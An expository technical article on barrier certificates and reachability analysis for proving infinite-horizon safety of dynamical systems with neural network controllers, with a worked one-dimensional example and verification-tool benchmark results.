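# Barrier Certificates for Proving Infinite-Horizon Safety of Systems with Neural Network Controllers

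## Safety of a system steered by a neural network

A barrier certificate is a function that proves that a dynamical system never enters a set of forbidden states. It assigns each state a number that is zero or less wherever the system may start and positive wherever it must not go. If the function also satisfies an inequality that keeps this number from rising above zero while the system runs, it proves that the system is safe for all future time, without computing any trajectories. The idea comes from control theory and has roots in a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Its use on systems that contain neural networks is much more recent. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, used a barrier certificate to prove that a model car steered by a neural network never leaves a safe region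 around its path.

Neural networks now act as controllers in aerial navigation, road vehicles and legged robots (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). A trained network is a long formula with many fitted numbers. Engineers cannot tell by inspecting those numbers whether the machine will stay safe, so they look for a proof. A proof needs an exact definition of "safe", which starts with a model of the machine and its controller together.

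### The closed loop

Control engineers call the object under control the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, for instance its position and speed. Its input u is whatever the controller can set, such as a steering angle. In continuous time a differential equation gives the rate of change of the state:

ẋ = f(x, u)

A neural network controller is a trained network π, with its weights fixed, that maps the measured state to an input: u = π(x). Substituting the controller into the plant gives the closed-loop system:

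ẋ = f(x, π(x))

The system now has no free input, so its present state alone determines what happens next. Tuncali and colleagues add a measurement function between the plant and the network, because a controller may measure only part of the state. The substitution works the same way with this function, but it requires a network without memory. A recurrent network carries internal values from one moment to the next, so those values must be added to x for the state to determine the future.

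Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes the results through an activation function. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes max(v, 0), so it keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

The running example is a very small closed loop. The plant is ẋ = x + u, where the state x is a single number, and the controller is a one-neuron network, u = −3 tanh(x). Without a controller, the state would grow exponentially away from zero, and the network pushes it back. The closed loop is ẋ = x − 3 tanh(x). The system may start anywhere with |x| ≤ 1 and must never reach |x| ≥ 2.

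Each starting state has exactly one future, by Picard's existence theorem, if the right-hand side of the closed loop is Lipschitz, which means that some constant L satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all pairs of states. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) notes that a network meets this condition if its weights are finite and its activations are, for example, tanh or ReLU. This is because a network is a chain of Lipschitz functions, and such a chain is itself Lipschitz. The plant has to meet the condition too. If the whole loop is Lipschitz over the entire state space, the solution also exists for all time, a fact that *Universal Approximation Property of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) takes as its starting point. If the condition holds only locally, as Tuncali and colleagues assume, the solution is still unique, but it may go to infinity in finite time. In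 the running example, the slope of x − 3 tanh(x) lies between −2 and 1 everywhere, so the condition holds globally with L = 2.

Many analyses use discrete time instead, where the loop is a map from one state to the next:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)))

Akinwande and colleagues build this map by taking a short step of length δ along the velocity. They add a disturbance that can take any value in a given set, so one state can have many successors.

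A digital controller reads the state every δ seconds, computes an input and holds that input constant until the next reading, while the plant keeps moving continuously. Engineers call this a zero-order hold. In slightly simplified notation from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), the plant follows ẋ(τ) = f(x(τ), π(x(iδ))) for τ between iδ and (i+1)δ. Between readings, the plant's future depends on its present state, the held input and the time since the last reading.

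The choice among these models can change whether the system is found to be safe. In the running example with a hold, starting from x = 1, the network outputs about −2.285, and while that input stays in place the state follows x(t) = 2.285 − 1.285eᵗ. The state reaches −2 after about 1.2 time units, so any controller that waits longer than that between updates is unsafe. The discrete model with a step of 1.3 moves from 1 to −0.67, and no trajectory that starts in the interval from −1 to 1 ever leaves it, so this model is safe forever even though the held system it represents is unsafe.

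Researchers meet the same problem on larger systems. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (Schutz, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a simple plant (an object with a position and a velocity, pushed by a force) in which a sequence of inputs respects every limit at the sampling instants but breaks one between them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of five verification tools. One tool treated the feedback as continuous where the others used a hold, and its results differed from theirs on two of the 12 benchmarks.

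### Safe until when?

The system may start in any state in the initial set X₀ and must never enter a state in the unsafe set Xᵤ. The reachable set R(T) contains every state that some trajectory from X₀ visits between time 0 and time T. The system is safe up to time T if R(T) and Xᵤ share no states, and safe for all time if this holds for every T.

Most closed-loop tools are designed to prove safety over a finite time window. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the tools have to show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds. The longest window among the 12 benchmarks is 40 seconds, for a spacecraft docking with another. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that such guarantees often cover too little time to be useful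 on the road, since a cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. The same need arises in medicine. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) study a network that chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too high a concentration can damage the kidneys, so they want a proof that the concentration in their model stays below the limit after any number of doses.

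Proving safety over a bounded time window is enough for some tasks, such as an encounter between two aircraft or a docking manoeuvre, because they end. For a machine that keeps running indefinitely, the proof must cover all future time.

Forward invariance makes it possible to prove safety over an infinite horizon without reasoning explicitly about time. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory leaves it once inside. If such a set contains all of X₀ and none of Xᵤ, every trajectory starts and stays inside it, so none reaches an unsafe state. Every safe system has such a set, because the set of all states it ever reaches is forward invariant, contains X₀ and misses Xᵤ. Schutz and colleagues work with a related notion, control invariance, which requires only that some suitable input exist at each state. That is too weak here, because the network's weights are fixed and safety depends on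 the input it actually computes.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a control loop with a ReLU controller reaches a given set of states. This holds even for trivial plants and fixed-depth networks with three inputs and three outputs. Every sound method, including barrier certificates, must therefore fail to give an answer on some systems.

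Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger. If this set does not overlap Xᵤ, the system is safe. If it does, the system may still be safe, because the states in the overlap may be ones it never reaches. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) calls this result "inconclusive".

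*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) includes an example of a piecewise linear plant controlled by a small ReLU network. The over-approximation of the reachable set up to time 5 does not intersect the unsafe region, which proves the system safe up to that time. The over-approximation up to time 10 does intersect it. None of 400 simulated trajectories enters the unsafe region, but safety up to time 10 remains undecided because the simulations don't cover every possible trajectory and the over-approximation may include states the system never reaches.

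Proving that a system is unsafe requires an actual trajectory from X₀ into Xᵤ. Simulated trajectories need checking, because simulators round numbers and take finite steps. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, CORA, one of the tools in the 2025 comparison, first searches for an unsafe trajectory by random simulation and then confirms it with a rigorous set computation.

### What checking the network alone leaves out

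There is a large body of work on verifying neural networks in isolation, but the safety of a system steered by a network also depends on how the network and the plant act on each other over time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) defines open-loop verification, which considers the network alone, as showing that no input from a given set produces an output in a given set of bad outputs. Closed-loop verification considers the network and the plant together.

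The running example shows why the first cannot replace the second. An open-loop verifier can prove that −3 tanh(x) always has the opposite sign to x, so the controller always pushes towards zero, and that its output never exceeds 3 in size. Now swap the plant for ẋ = 3x + u. The network is the same and every fact about it still holds. But 3x is larger than 3 tanh(x) for every positive x, so a state that starts at 1 moves outward and passes 2. No collection of facts about the network can decide the question until someone brings in the plant. (Once someone has worked out from the plant which property the network needs, an open-loop tool can check it, and some proofs of infinite-time safety go exactly this way.)

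The best-known practical case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table of turn advisories, and 45 neural networks then compressed an early version of that table by a factor of 1,000. These networks became a standard test for open-loop tools. A typical property requires the network to command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead checked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line, and an aircraft that follows each advisory at once and exactly, all of which make the problem easier for the networks. They searched backwards from the collision states on a version of the system that rounds the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft before a network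 runs, then replayed the results on the original system, without the rounding. They usually needed less than a minute to find a starting state from which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. In one case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the network commands a turn that takes it back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran tested whether random simulation would have caught this. For each of two kinds of encounter, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. Batches had 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. The random runs also missed whole regions of the problem. In the vertical case, the fastest aircraft in a collision across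 all 150 million runs was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

More runs would narrow such gaps but not close them, because a continuous initial set contains infinitely many starting states. Longer runs can also miss failures, because for any run length, a state could drift too slowly to become unsafe before the run ends. For example, a state that drifts outward from 0 by 0.001 per second takes 2,000 seconds to reach 2, so a 1,000-second simulation would end before the failure.

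The running example is milder, but it also diverges from some starting states. Since tanh never exceeds 1, the controller saturates at 3, while the outward push of the plant grows with x without limit. The two balance where x = 3 tanh(x), at about |x| = 2.985, and the system diverges from any state further out. A safety proof therefore has to take the starting state into account. It must show that every trajectory that begins with |x| ≤ 1 keeps |x| below 2 forever.

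## Why reachability analysis usually stops at a finite time

Reachability analysis attempts such a proof by following all trajectories at once. It starts from the whole initial set and computes, one control period at a time, an over-approximation (also called an enclosure) of the states the system can occupy.

### One cycle of the computation

Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, describe the cycle for a controller that holds its input between readings. The tool JuliaReach runs this algorithm:

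1. Take an enclosure of the states at the moment the controller reads them.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that enclosure.
3. Join the bounds to the states, so that each state carries its held input as extra coordinates.
4. Propagate the plant through one control period. This gives an enclosure of every state visited during the period and a smaller one of the states at its end, which starts the next cycle.

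The running example shows how much the joining step matters. If the controller holds its input for 0.1 time units, the plant ẋ = x + u takes x to about 1.105x + 0.105u. Over the initial set [−1, 1], the network's output lies in [−2.285, 2.285]. A tool that stores only these two intervals has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 2.285, although the network outputs −2.285 there. Its bound on |x| rises from 1 to 1.345, 1.762 and 2.245 over three periods. By then the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, even though the true states have been moving towards zero.

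A tool can compute a much tighter bound by tracking which input goes with which state. For |x| ≤ 1, the output −3 tanh(x) stays within 0.246 of the straight line −2.285x. If the tool uses this line instead of the interval, the next state is 0.865x plus an error of at most 0.026, so |x| is at most 0.891, compared with the exact bound of 0.865.

How much of this dependency survives is largely a matter of how the tool stores sets. The simplest choice is a box, which is one interval per coordinate. Boxes are cheap, and they lose every link between coordinates. A zonotope is a centre c plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1:

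x = c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ

Coordinates that share the same ζ stay linked. Multiplying by a layer's weights and adding its constants maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, but an activation function bends the set. Because zonotopes are always convex and symmetric about their centre, the tool must enclose the bent set in a larger zonotope. A Taylor model can follow the bend with a polynomial, and it adds an interval, called the remainder, to cover the polynomial's error. This error accumulates in the remainder, which isn't linked to anything else.

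Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so they must convert between the two in every cycle. In one example, a coordinate is 0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The zonotope keeps the linear terms, but the square term, which lies between 0 and 0.6, becomes 0.3 plus an error of up to 0.3, and the dependence of that error on x₁ is lost. To reduce this loss, they keep the Taylor model of the state from the previous cycle and replace only the part that describes the inputs. With this change, their tool became the first to analyse every problem in that year's competition for such tools.

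### The wrapping effect

A small loss in one cycle grows over later cycles because each cycle starts from the previous enclosure and propagates all the states in it, including those the system never reaches. Numerical analysts call this growth the wrapping effect.

For example, suppose a system's state is a point in the plane, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. The system can start anywhere in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. No state ever gets further from the origin than the corners of the square, which are at distance √2 ≈ 1.41, and every state returns to its starting point after eight steps.

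Suppose an analysis tracks this system with axis-aligned boxes. After one step the square has rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners that contain no reachable states, so the new box is √2 times as wide again. After k steps the width has grown by a factor of 2^(k/2), which is 32 after 10 steps and 1,024 after 20. If the unsafe set were everything with a first coordinate of 10 or more, the box would first reach it at step 7.

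The box can grow even when the system is stable. If each step also shrinks the plane by 20%, all true states lie within 0.017 of the origin after 20 steps, but the box extends to 11.8 in each direction. This is because the box grows by a factor of 0.8 × √2 ≈ 1.13 at each step.

A pure rotation causes no loss of precision with zonotopes, because it only rotates their generators. But with a neural network in the loop, each activation function adds new error terms, and a tool that kept a generator for each one would soon run out of memory. Tools therefore merge generators from time to time, which wraps the set in a larger one each time.

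In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) measured how much these losses enlarge the reachable set of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A second network, trained to generate camera images, stands in for the real camera. An earlier method divided the states into rectangular cells, bounded the steering command for each cell separately from the state, and rounded the result outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues instead analysed the network and the aircraft's motion as one function, and computed several steps before rounding. The earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency braking system with larger images, the earlier method could not prove any starting state safe.

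Another remedy is to split the initial set into small pieces and analyse each one, since a network is closer to linear over a small region. The computation required rises steeply with dimension. For example, halving a box along each of 12 coordinates produces 4,096 boxes to analyse.

### Two reasons for the finite horizon

Each cycle of the analysis covers one control period, so even a tool that made no errors would have a proof for only K periods after K cycles. Consider x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w, where the disturbance w can take any value between −1 and 1 and the system starts at 0. The exact reachable set extends to 1 after one step, then to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. It approaches 2 but never gets there, so no finite number of steps produces the complete set. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (2015) describes the general result for stable linear systems, that the reachable sets grow towards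 a bounded limit but can take infinitely many iterations to reach it. In *Safety verification and reachability analysis for hybrid systems*, Guéguen, Lefebvre and colleagues point out that there may be no limit at all for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps.

Compounding error is a separate obstacle, and it often ends the analysis earlier. Once the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, computing further cycles cannot undo the overlap. Sirman and colleagues give this as their reason for not using the closed-loop tools NNV and Verisig 2.0 on their antibiotic controller. The number of cycles matters as well as the length of time. In one competition benchmark, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart for 10 seconds and updates every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 cycles. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that this high frequency is why most tools fail on the benchmark.

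The distinction matters in practice, because a better set representation delays the overlap but does nothing about the endless sequence of periods.

### When a finite computation covers all time

Reachability analysis can sometimes prove safety at every future step, when one enclosure of the reachable states lies inside an earlier one. Call the state that follows a given state one control period later its successor. Let E₀ contain the initial set, and let each Eₖ₊₁ contain the successors of every state in Eₖ. Suppose that some Eₙ lies inside an earlier enclosure Eₘ, and let S be the union of E₀ to Eₙ₋₁. The successor of any state in S lies in one of E₁ to Eₙ, and these are all contained in S because Eₙ lies inside Eₘ. Every trajectory that starts in S therefore stays in S, so if S contains no unsafe state, the system is safe at every step.

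This argument needs some conditions:

- **The rule must be the same at every step.** F may not depend on the clock, and anything the controller remembers must be part of the state. If there is a disturbance, it must come from the same set of values each time, and Eₖ₊₁ must cover all of its effects.
- **Each enclosure must cover the successors of the whole enclosure before it.** A tool that computes the tenth set directly from the initial set, by treating ten steps as one large function, gets a tighter result but breaks this chain. It can still compare the tenth set with the exact initial set. If every trajectory is back inside X₀ after ten steps, the next ten steps can only repeat what the tool has already covered. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) proves a version of this for sets computed backwards in time, where the earlier set in the comparison is likewise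 exact.
- **The motion between readings must be safe too.** S describes only the moments at which the controller reads the state, so the enclosures over the first n periods must also miss the unsafe set.

The running example passes the test after one cycle. The straight-line bound shows that every state starting between −1 and 1 stays in that range throughout the cycle and ends it between −0.891 and 0.891. The system with a 0.1 hold is therefore safe for all time. With separate intervals for state and input, the enclosure grows in every cycle, so the test never succeeds.

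The outcome depends on whether the system contracts faster than the enclosures inflate. In the rotation example with boxes, a system that shrinks by 30% per step passes at the first step, because 0.7 × √2 is about 0.99, but one that shrinks by 20% never passes. The taxiing analysis by Cai and colleagues also ended with a converged set.

Some systems fail the test however precise the tool is. When the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w starts from 0, its reachable set keeps growing, so no later set fits inside an earlier one. A variable that drifts forever has the same effect. For example, the cruise control benchmark describes the two cars by their positions along the road, which increase as long as they drive, so an analyst would first have to rewrite the model in terms of the distance between them.

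For 0.5x + w, the problem is easy to avoid by starting from a larger set than necessary. If that set runs from −3 to 3, the next one runs only from −2.5 to 2.5. Choosing the larger set amounts to guessing a forward invariant set and checking it with one step, which is how an invariance proof works. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (2020) uses this one-step condition to define a robust invariant set, requiring every possible successor of a state in the set to also be in the set. The containment test establishes the same condition for S, but it builds S forwards from the initial set out of many small pieces, whereas a barrier certificate describes this kind of region with a single function.

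Teuber and colleagues tried combining reachability analysis with a known invariant set. They used the reachability tool NNV to check whether a cruise control network keeps the system inside the set for one step. The set contains the states from which full braking still prevents a crash, and its boundary is curved because braking distance grows with the square of speed. NNV accepts only flat-sided sets, so the invariant set has to be approximated. An approximation that covers the whole invariant set also includes states outside it, so the check fails immediately. One that fits inside leaves out states near the edge, where a wrong decision is most dangerous. With one choice of settings, the check passed a network that they knew to cause crashes.

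### What current tools achieve

The best public comparison is a yearly friendly competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before and on the same hardware, a server with a 64-core processor. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof on eight of the benchmarks. NNV did not take part in 2026, so the table uses the times Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported for 2025.

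| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s | 99 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s | no proof |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 27 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof | no proof |
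| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof | no proof |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 227 s, smaller initial set | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s | 25 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The fourth tool of 2026, immrax, proved the cruise control case in 0.12 seconds, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously.

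Many of these problems take seconds, even though each proof covers infinitely many trajectories. However, the problems are small. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and some initial sets are tiny. In the cruise control benchmark, each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor case if the starting intervals shrink from ±0.4 to ±0.004. Splitting the initial set accounts for some of the long run times. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces, and NNV cut the pendulum's into 1,400.

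How a controller is trained can matter as much as the choice of verification tool. The navigation benchmark has a standard controller, trained on single points, and a second one trained on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the set-trained controller.

Between the two years, the tools improved mostly in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the list of solved problems hardly changed. Docking remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety condition, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. Error growth seems to contribute, since they also report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" while the simulated trajectories look stable. JuliaReach succeeds if the range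 of starting velocities is halved.

Two other well-known tools, Verisig and POLAR, entered in neither year. Verisig rewrites a network with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped curves like tanh) as a system of differential equations and analyzes the whole loop with a Taylor model tool. According to Schilling and colleagues, this preserves dependencies, but it does not work for ReLU networks, and the number of variables grows with the number of neurons. Teuber and colleagues tested POLAR and several other tools on a cruise control network with four layers of 64 neurons, using just 0.009% of the states they wanted to cover. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, which is one control period. POLAR, CORA and JuliaReach gave no answer in any of the configurations tried (12, 10 and 4 respectively). Teuber and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used 2022 versions of the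 tools, so their figures may understate how well the tools can perform. Still, the contrast with the competition suggests that short run times depend heavily on the network and the starting region.

### Where reachability analysis does better

Many useful requirements involve time, and a forward invariant set doesn't show when anything happens. In the single pendulum benchmark, the angle must lie between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start, but it may be larger before then. A reachability tool checks this directly, using only the enclosures for that half second.

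Goal reaching works similarly. According to Schilling and colleagues, proving that no trajectory reaches a set requires that the enclosures not overlap it, while proving that every trajectory reaches it requires a whole enclosure to lie inside it. In the unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car must arrive in a small target region within 10 seconds. Simulated trajectories get there only at the last moment, but JuliaReach still takes only 7 seconds to prove that the car arrives, after splitting the initial set into 21 boxes. A proof that the car avoids unsafe states would not show that it reaches the target, since a car that never moves can also avoid them.

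For a task that ends, the algorithm in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) stops tracking states once they lie in a target set that marks the end of the task. If all states reach this set within the allotted steps, the proof covers the whole task.

Reachability tools can also prove that a system is unsafe. In the airplane benchmark, JuliaReach computes the trajectory from one corner of the initial set with guaranteed error bounds and, in 2 seconds, confirms a violation within seven control periods. A failed search for a barrier certificate does not show whether the system is unsafe or the search was too narrow.

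Finally, the user supplies only the model, the sets and some precision settings. Reachability analysis computes the enclosures from these, whereas a barrier certificate is a function that a person or an algorithm must find first.

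## How a barrier certificate proves safety for all time

If such a function B can never rise from 0 or below to a positive value along a trajectory, then no trajectory that starts in X₀ can reach Xᵤ. An inequality about single states is enough to guarantee this condition. That makes the method useful, because checking the condition directly on trajectories seems as hard as checking safety itself.

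In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed using such functions to verify safety without computing reachable sets. Hybrid systems can switch between modes, such as when a heater turns on or off. Each mode gets its own function, and B must not jump above 0 when the mode changes. Prajna had introduced barrier certificates a year earlier to test whether nonlinear models fit measured data. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the name comes from optimisation, where a barrier function penalises undesirable regions so that the solution stays out of them.

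The mathematical core is Nagumo's theorem of 1942. In a system where each state has only one future, a closed set is forward invariant exactly when the velocity at every point of its boundary is tangent to the set or points into it. Ames and colleagues note that Bony and Brezis rediscovered this around 1970, and that researchers working on barrier certificates seem to have found it independently again. Nagumo wrote in German, and no English version appeared until Menner and Lavretsky's *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024).

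### The theorem and its proof

Take the closed loop ẋ = f(x, π(x)) and a continuously differentiable function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀
- B(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ
- ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0

Then no trajectory that starts in X₀ ever reaches Xᵤ.

The gradient ∇B(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of B and points in the direction in which B grows fastest. Its dot product with the velocity is the Lie derivative, the rate at which B changes as the system moves through x. The flow condition is the inequality on this derivative, and it means that wherever B is 0, the velocity points towards the side where B is negative.

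The proof assumes that an unsafe trajectory exists and looks at the moment when B first becomes positive:

1. Let x(t) be a trajectory that starts in X₀ and is in Xᵤ at some time T, and write b(t) = B(x(t)). Then b(0) ≤ 0 and b(T) > 0. Since neither the state nor B makes jumps, b is continuous.
2. Let t* be the last moment before b first becomes positive. Up to and including t*, b is at most 0, and b takes positive values arbitrarily soon after t*. By continuity, b(t*) = 0.
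3. The state x(t*) therefore has B = 0, so the flow condition applies to it. By the chain rule, the derivative of b at t* is the Lie derivative of B at x(t*), which is negative.
4. A function that is 0 at t* and has a negative derivative there stays below 0 for some short interval after t*. This contradicts step 2, so the unsafe trajectory cannot exist.

This strict version of the theorem comes from Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005). The 2004 theorem also allowed a Lie derivative of 0, which does not always guarantee safety. Tuncali and colleagues use the strict conditions for neural network controllers, as does *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020).

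T can be any number, so the proof holds for as long as the trajectory exists. A trajectory can stop existing only by going to infinity in finite time, which is impossible if the states with B ≤ 0 form a bounded set. In that case, the trajectory continues forever.

### The proof in discrete time

In discrete time the state jumps from x(k) to x(k+1), so it can go from a state where B is −1 to one where B is 1 without ever having B = 0. The condition therefore has to cover more than the zero level. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, impose this step condition on every state x outside Xᵤ, where x⁺ is the state that follows x and λ is a constant between 0 and 1:

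B(x⁺) ≤ λB(x)

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At step 0 the state is in X₀, so B(x(0)) ≤ 0. Suppose B(x(k)) ≤ 0 for some k. Then x(k) is not in Xᵤ, because B is positive there, so the step condition applies and gives B(x(k+1)) ≤ λB(x(k)). The right-hand side is at most 0 because λ is not negative. B is therefore at most 0 at every step, so the state never enters Xᵤ. The argument uses no derivatives, and B does not have to be continuous.

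*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) relates barrier certificates to inductive invariants, a standard tool for verifying software and hardware. An inductive invariant is a property that holds in every initial state and, whenever it holds in one state, also holds in the next. For a barrier certificate B, the property is "B is at most 0". Sirman and colleagues prove the safety of their antibiotic controller by the same kind of induction, over doses instead of time steps.

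### Where time drops out

Safety means that φ(t, x₀), the state the system reaches from x₀ after time t, lies outside Xᵤ for every x₀ in X₀ and every t ≥ 0. When the controller is a neural network, φ rarely has a formula.

The flow condition does not need to include t or φ because the velocity of the closed loop depends only on the present state. A trajectory has the same velocity at a given state on the zero level whether it arrives there after a second or after a year, so one check of that state covers every arrival. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing a condition on trajectories with a pointwise condition on states.

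A verifier must still check infinitely many states, but they form a fixed region that it can cover piece by piece. The network also appears only once in the inequality, whereas a reachability analysis of 500 control periods has to bound the effect of 500 successive network evaluations, each depending on the ones before it.

### What the zero level separates

The barrier is the zero level of B, the set of states where B = 0. With two state variables it is usually a curve, and with three a surface. The sublevel set, where B ≤ 0, contains X₀ and shares no state with Xᵤ. Both proofs hold for a trajectory that starts anywhere in the sublevel set, not only in X₀, so the sublevel set is forward invariant. It therefore contains the reachable set R(T) for every T. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) describes the sublevel set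 as an over-approximation of the reachable set, and the zero level as the boundary of that over-approximation.

The set where B ≤ 0 can be a very loose over-approximation of the reachable states. In continuous time, only its boundary has to be in the right place. Inside the set, B may rise and fall along a trajectory as long as it does not pass 0, and the strict theorem places no condition on the motion where B is positive. Prajna contrasts this freedom with an older approach, which finds the smallest invariant set around the initial set X₀ and then checks whether it avoids the unsafe set Xᵤ. If the invariant set must have a simple description, such as a polynomial of low degree, the smallest one may be hard to find, and it may overlap Xᵤ even when a larger one of a different shape does not.

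An example from Prajna's thesis has two state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂

The initial set is a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). The initial disc contains an unstable equilibrium at (√3, 0). A trajectory that starts exactly there stays there, while most that start nearby eventually move away, and the closer they start, the longer they can take to leave. For any finite time T, some trajectories are still close to this point at time T, and the exact reachable set up to T does not show where they go next. Prajna proves safety for all time with a polynomial of degree 4. Its value is about −3.2 at the centre of the initial disc and 7.8 at the centre of the unsafe one.

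### A certificate for the running example

For the running example, ẋ = x − 3 tanh(x), a suitable certificate is

B(x) = x² − 2.25

On the initial set, |x| ≤ 1, B is at most −1.25. On the unsafe set, |x| ≥ 2, B is at least 1.75. B is 0 at x = 1.5 and x = −1.5. At x = 1.5, the plant contributes 1.5 to the velocity and the network contributes −2.715, so the velocity is −1.215. The gradient 2x is 3, so the Lie derivative is about −3.65. At x = −1.5, the velocity and gradient both change sign, so the Lie derivative is the same. The system is therefore safe for all time, and checking the flow condition required the network's output at only these two states.

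The true reachable set is the interval from −1 to 1, because every trajectory that starts there moves towards 0 or stays at 0. The sublevel set, from −1.5 to 1.5, is 1.5 times as wide. More generally, B(x) = x² − c² has its zero level at |x| = c and is a valid certificate whenever 1 ≤ c < 2. The table shows what happens at other levels.

| Zero level at | Largest B on the initial set | Smallest B on the unsafe set | Lie derivative at the zero level | Result |
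|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 3.36 | −1.91 | fails on the initial set |
| 1.5 | −1.25 | 1.75 | −3.65 | valid |
| 2.5 | −5.25 | −2.25 | −2.30 | fails on the unsafe set |
| 3.1 | −8.61 | −5.61 | 0.70 | fails on the unsafe set and the flow condition |

With the level at 0.8, some starting states lie outside the barrier. The interval from −2.5 to 2.5 is forward invariant but includes unsafe states. A level of 3.1 is beyond the balance point at 2.985, so the state moves outwards through the barrier. If the unsafe set began at 3.5, the function with level 3.1 would have the right sign on both the initial and unsafe sets and would fail only the flow condition. The system would still be safe, and the certificate with level 1.5 would prove it.

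The same function also works for the version with a 0.1 hold, which already passed the containment test. From any state with |x| < 2, the next reading is closer to 0 or still at 0, so the step condition holds with λ = 1. The motion between readings is also safe because this one-dimensional plant moves in a single direction or stands still while the input is constant, so its state stays between two safe readings.

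### The trade with reachability analysis

Errors do not accumulate in a barrier proof because no check uses the result of another. At x = 1.5 in the running example, any network output below −1.5 satisfies the flow condition, and the actual output is −2.715. A verifier whose upper bound on the output is 1.2 too high can therefore still complete the proof. In reachability analysis, the same imprecision would enlarge the enclosure that the next cycle starts from.

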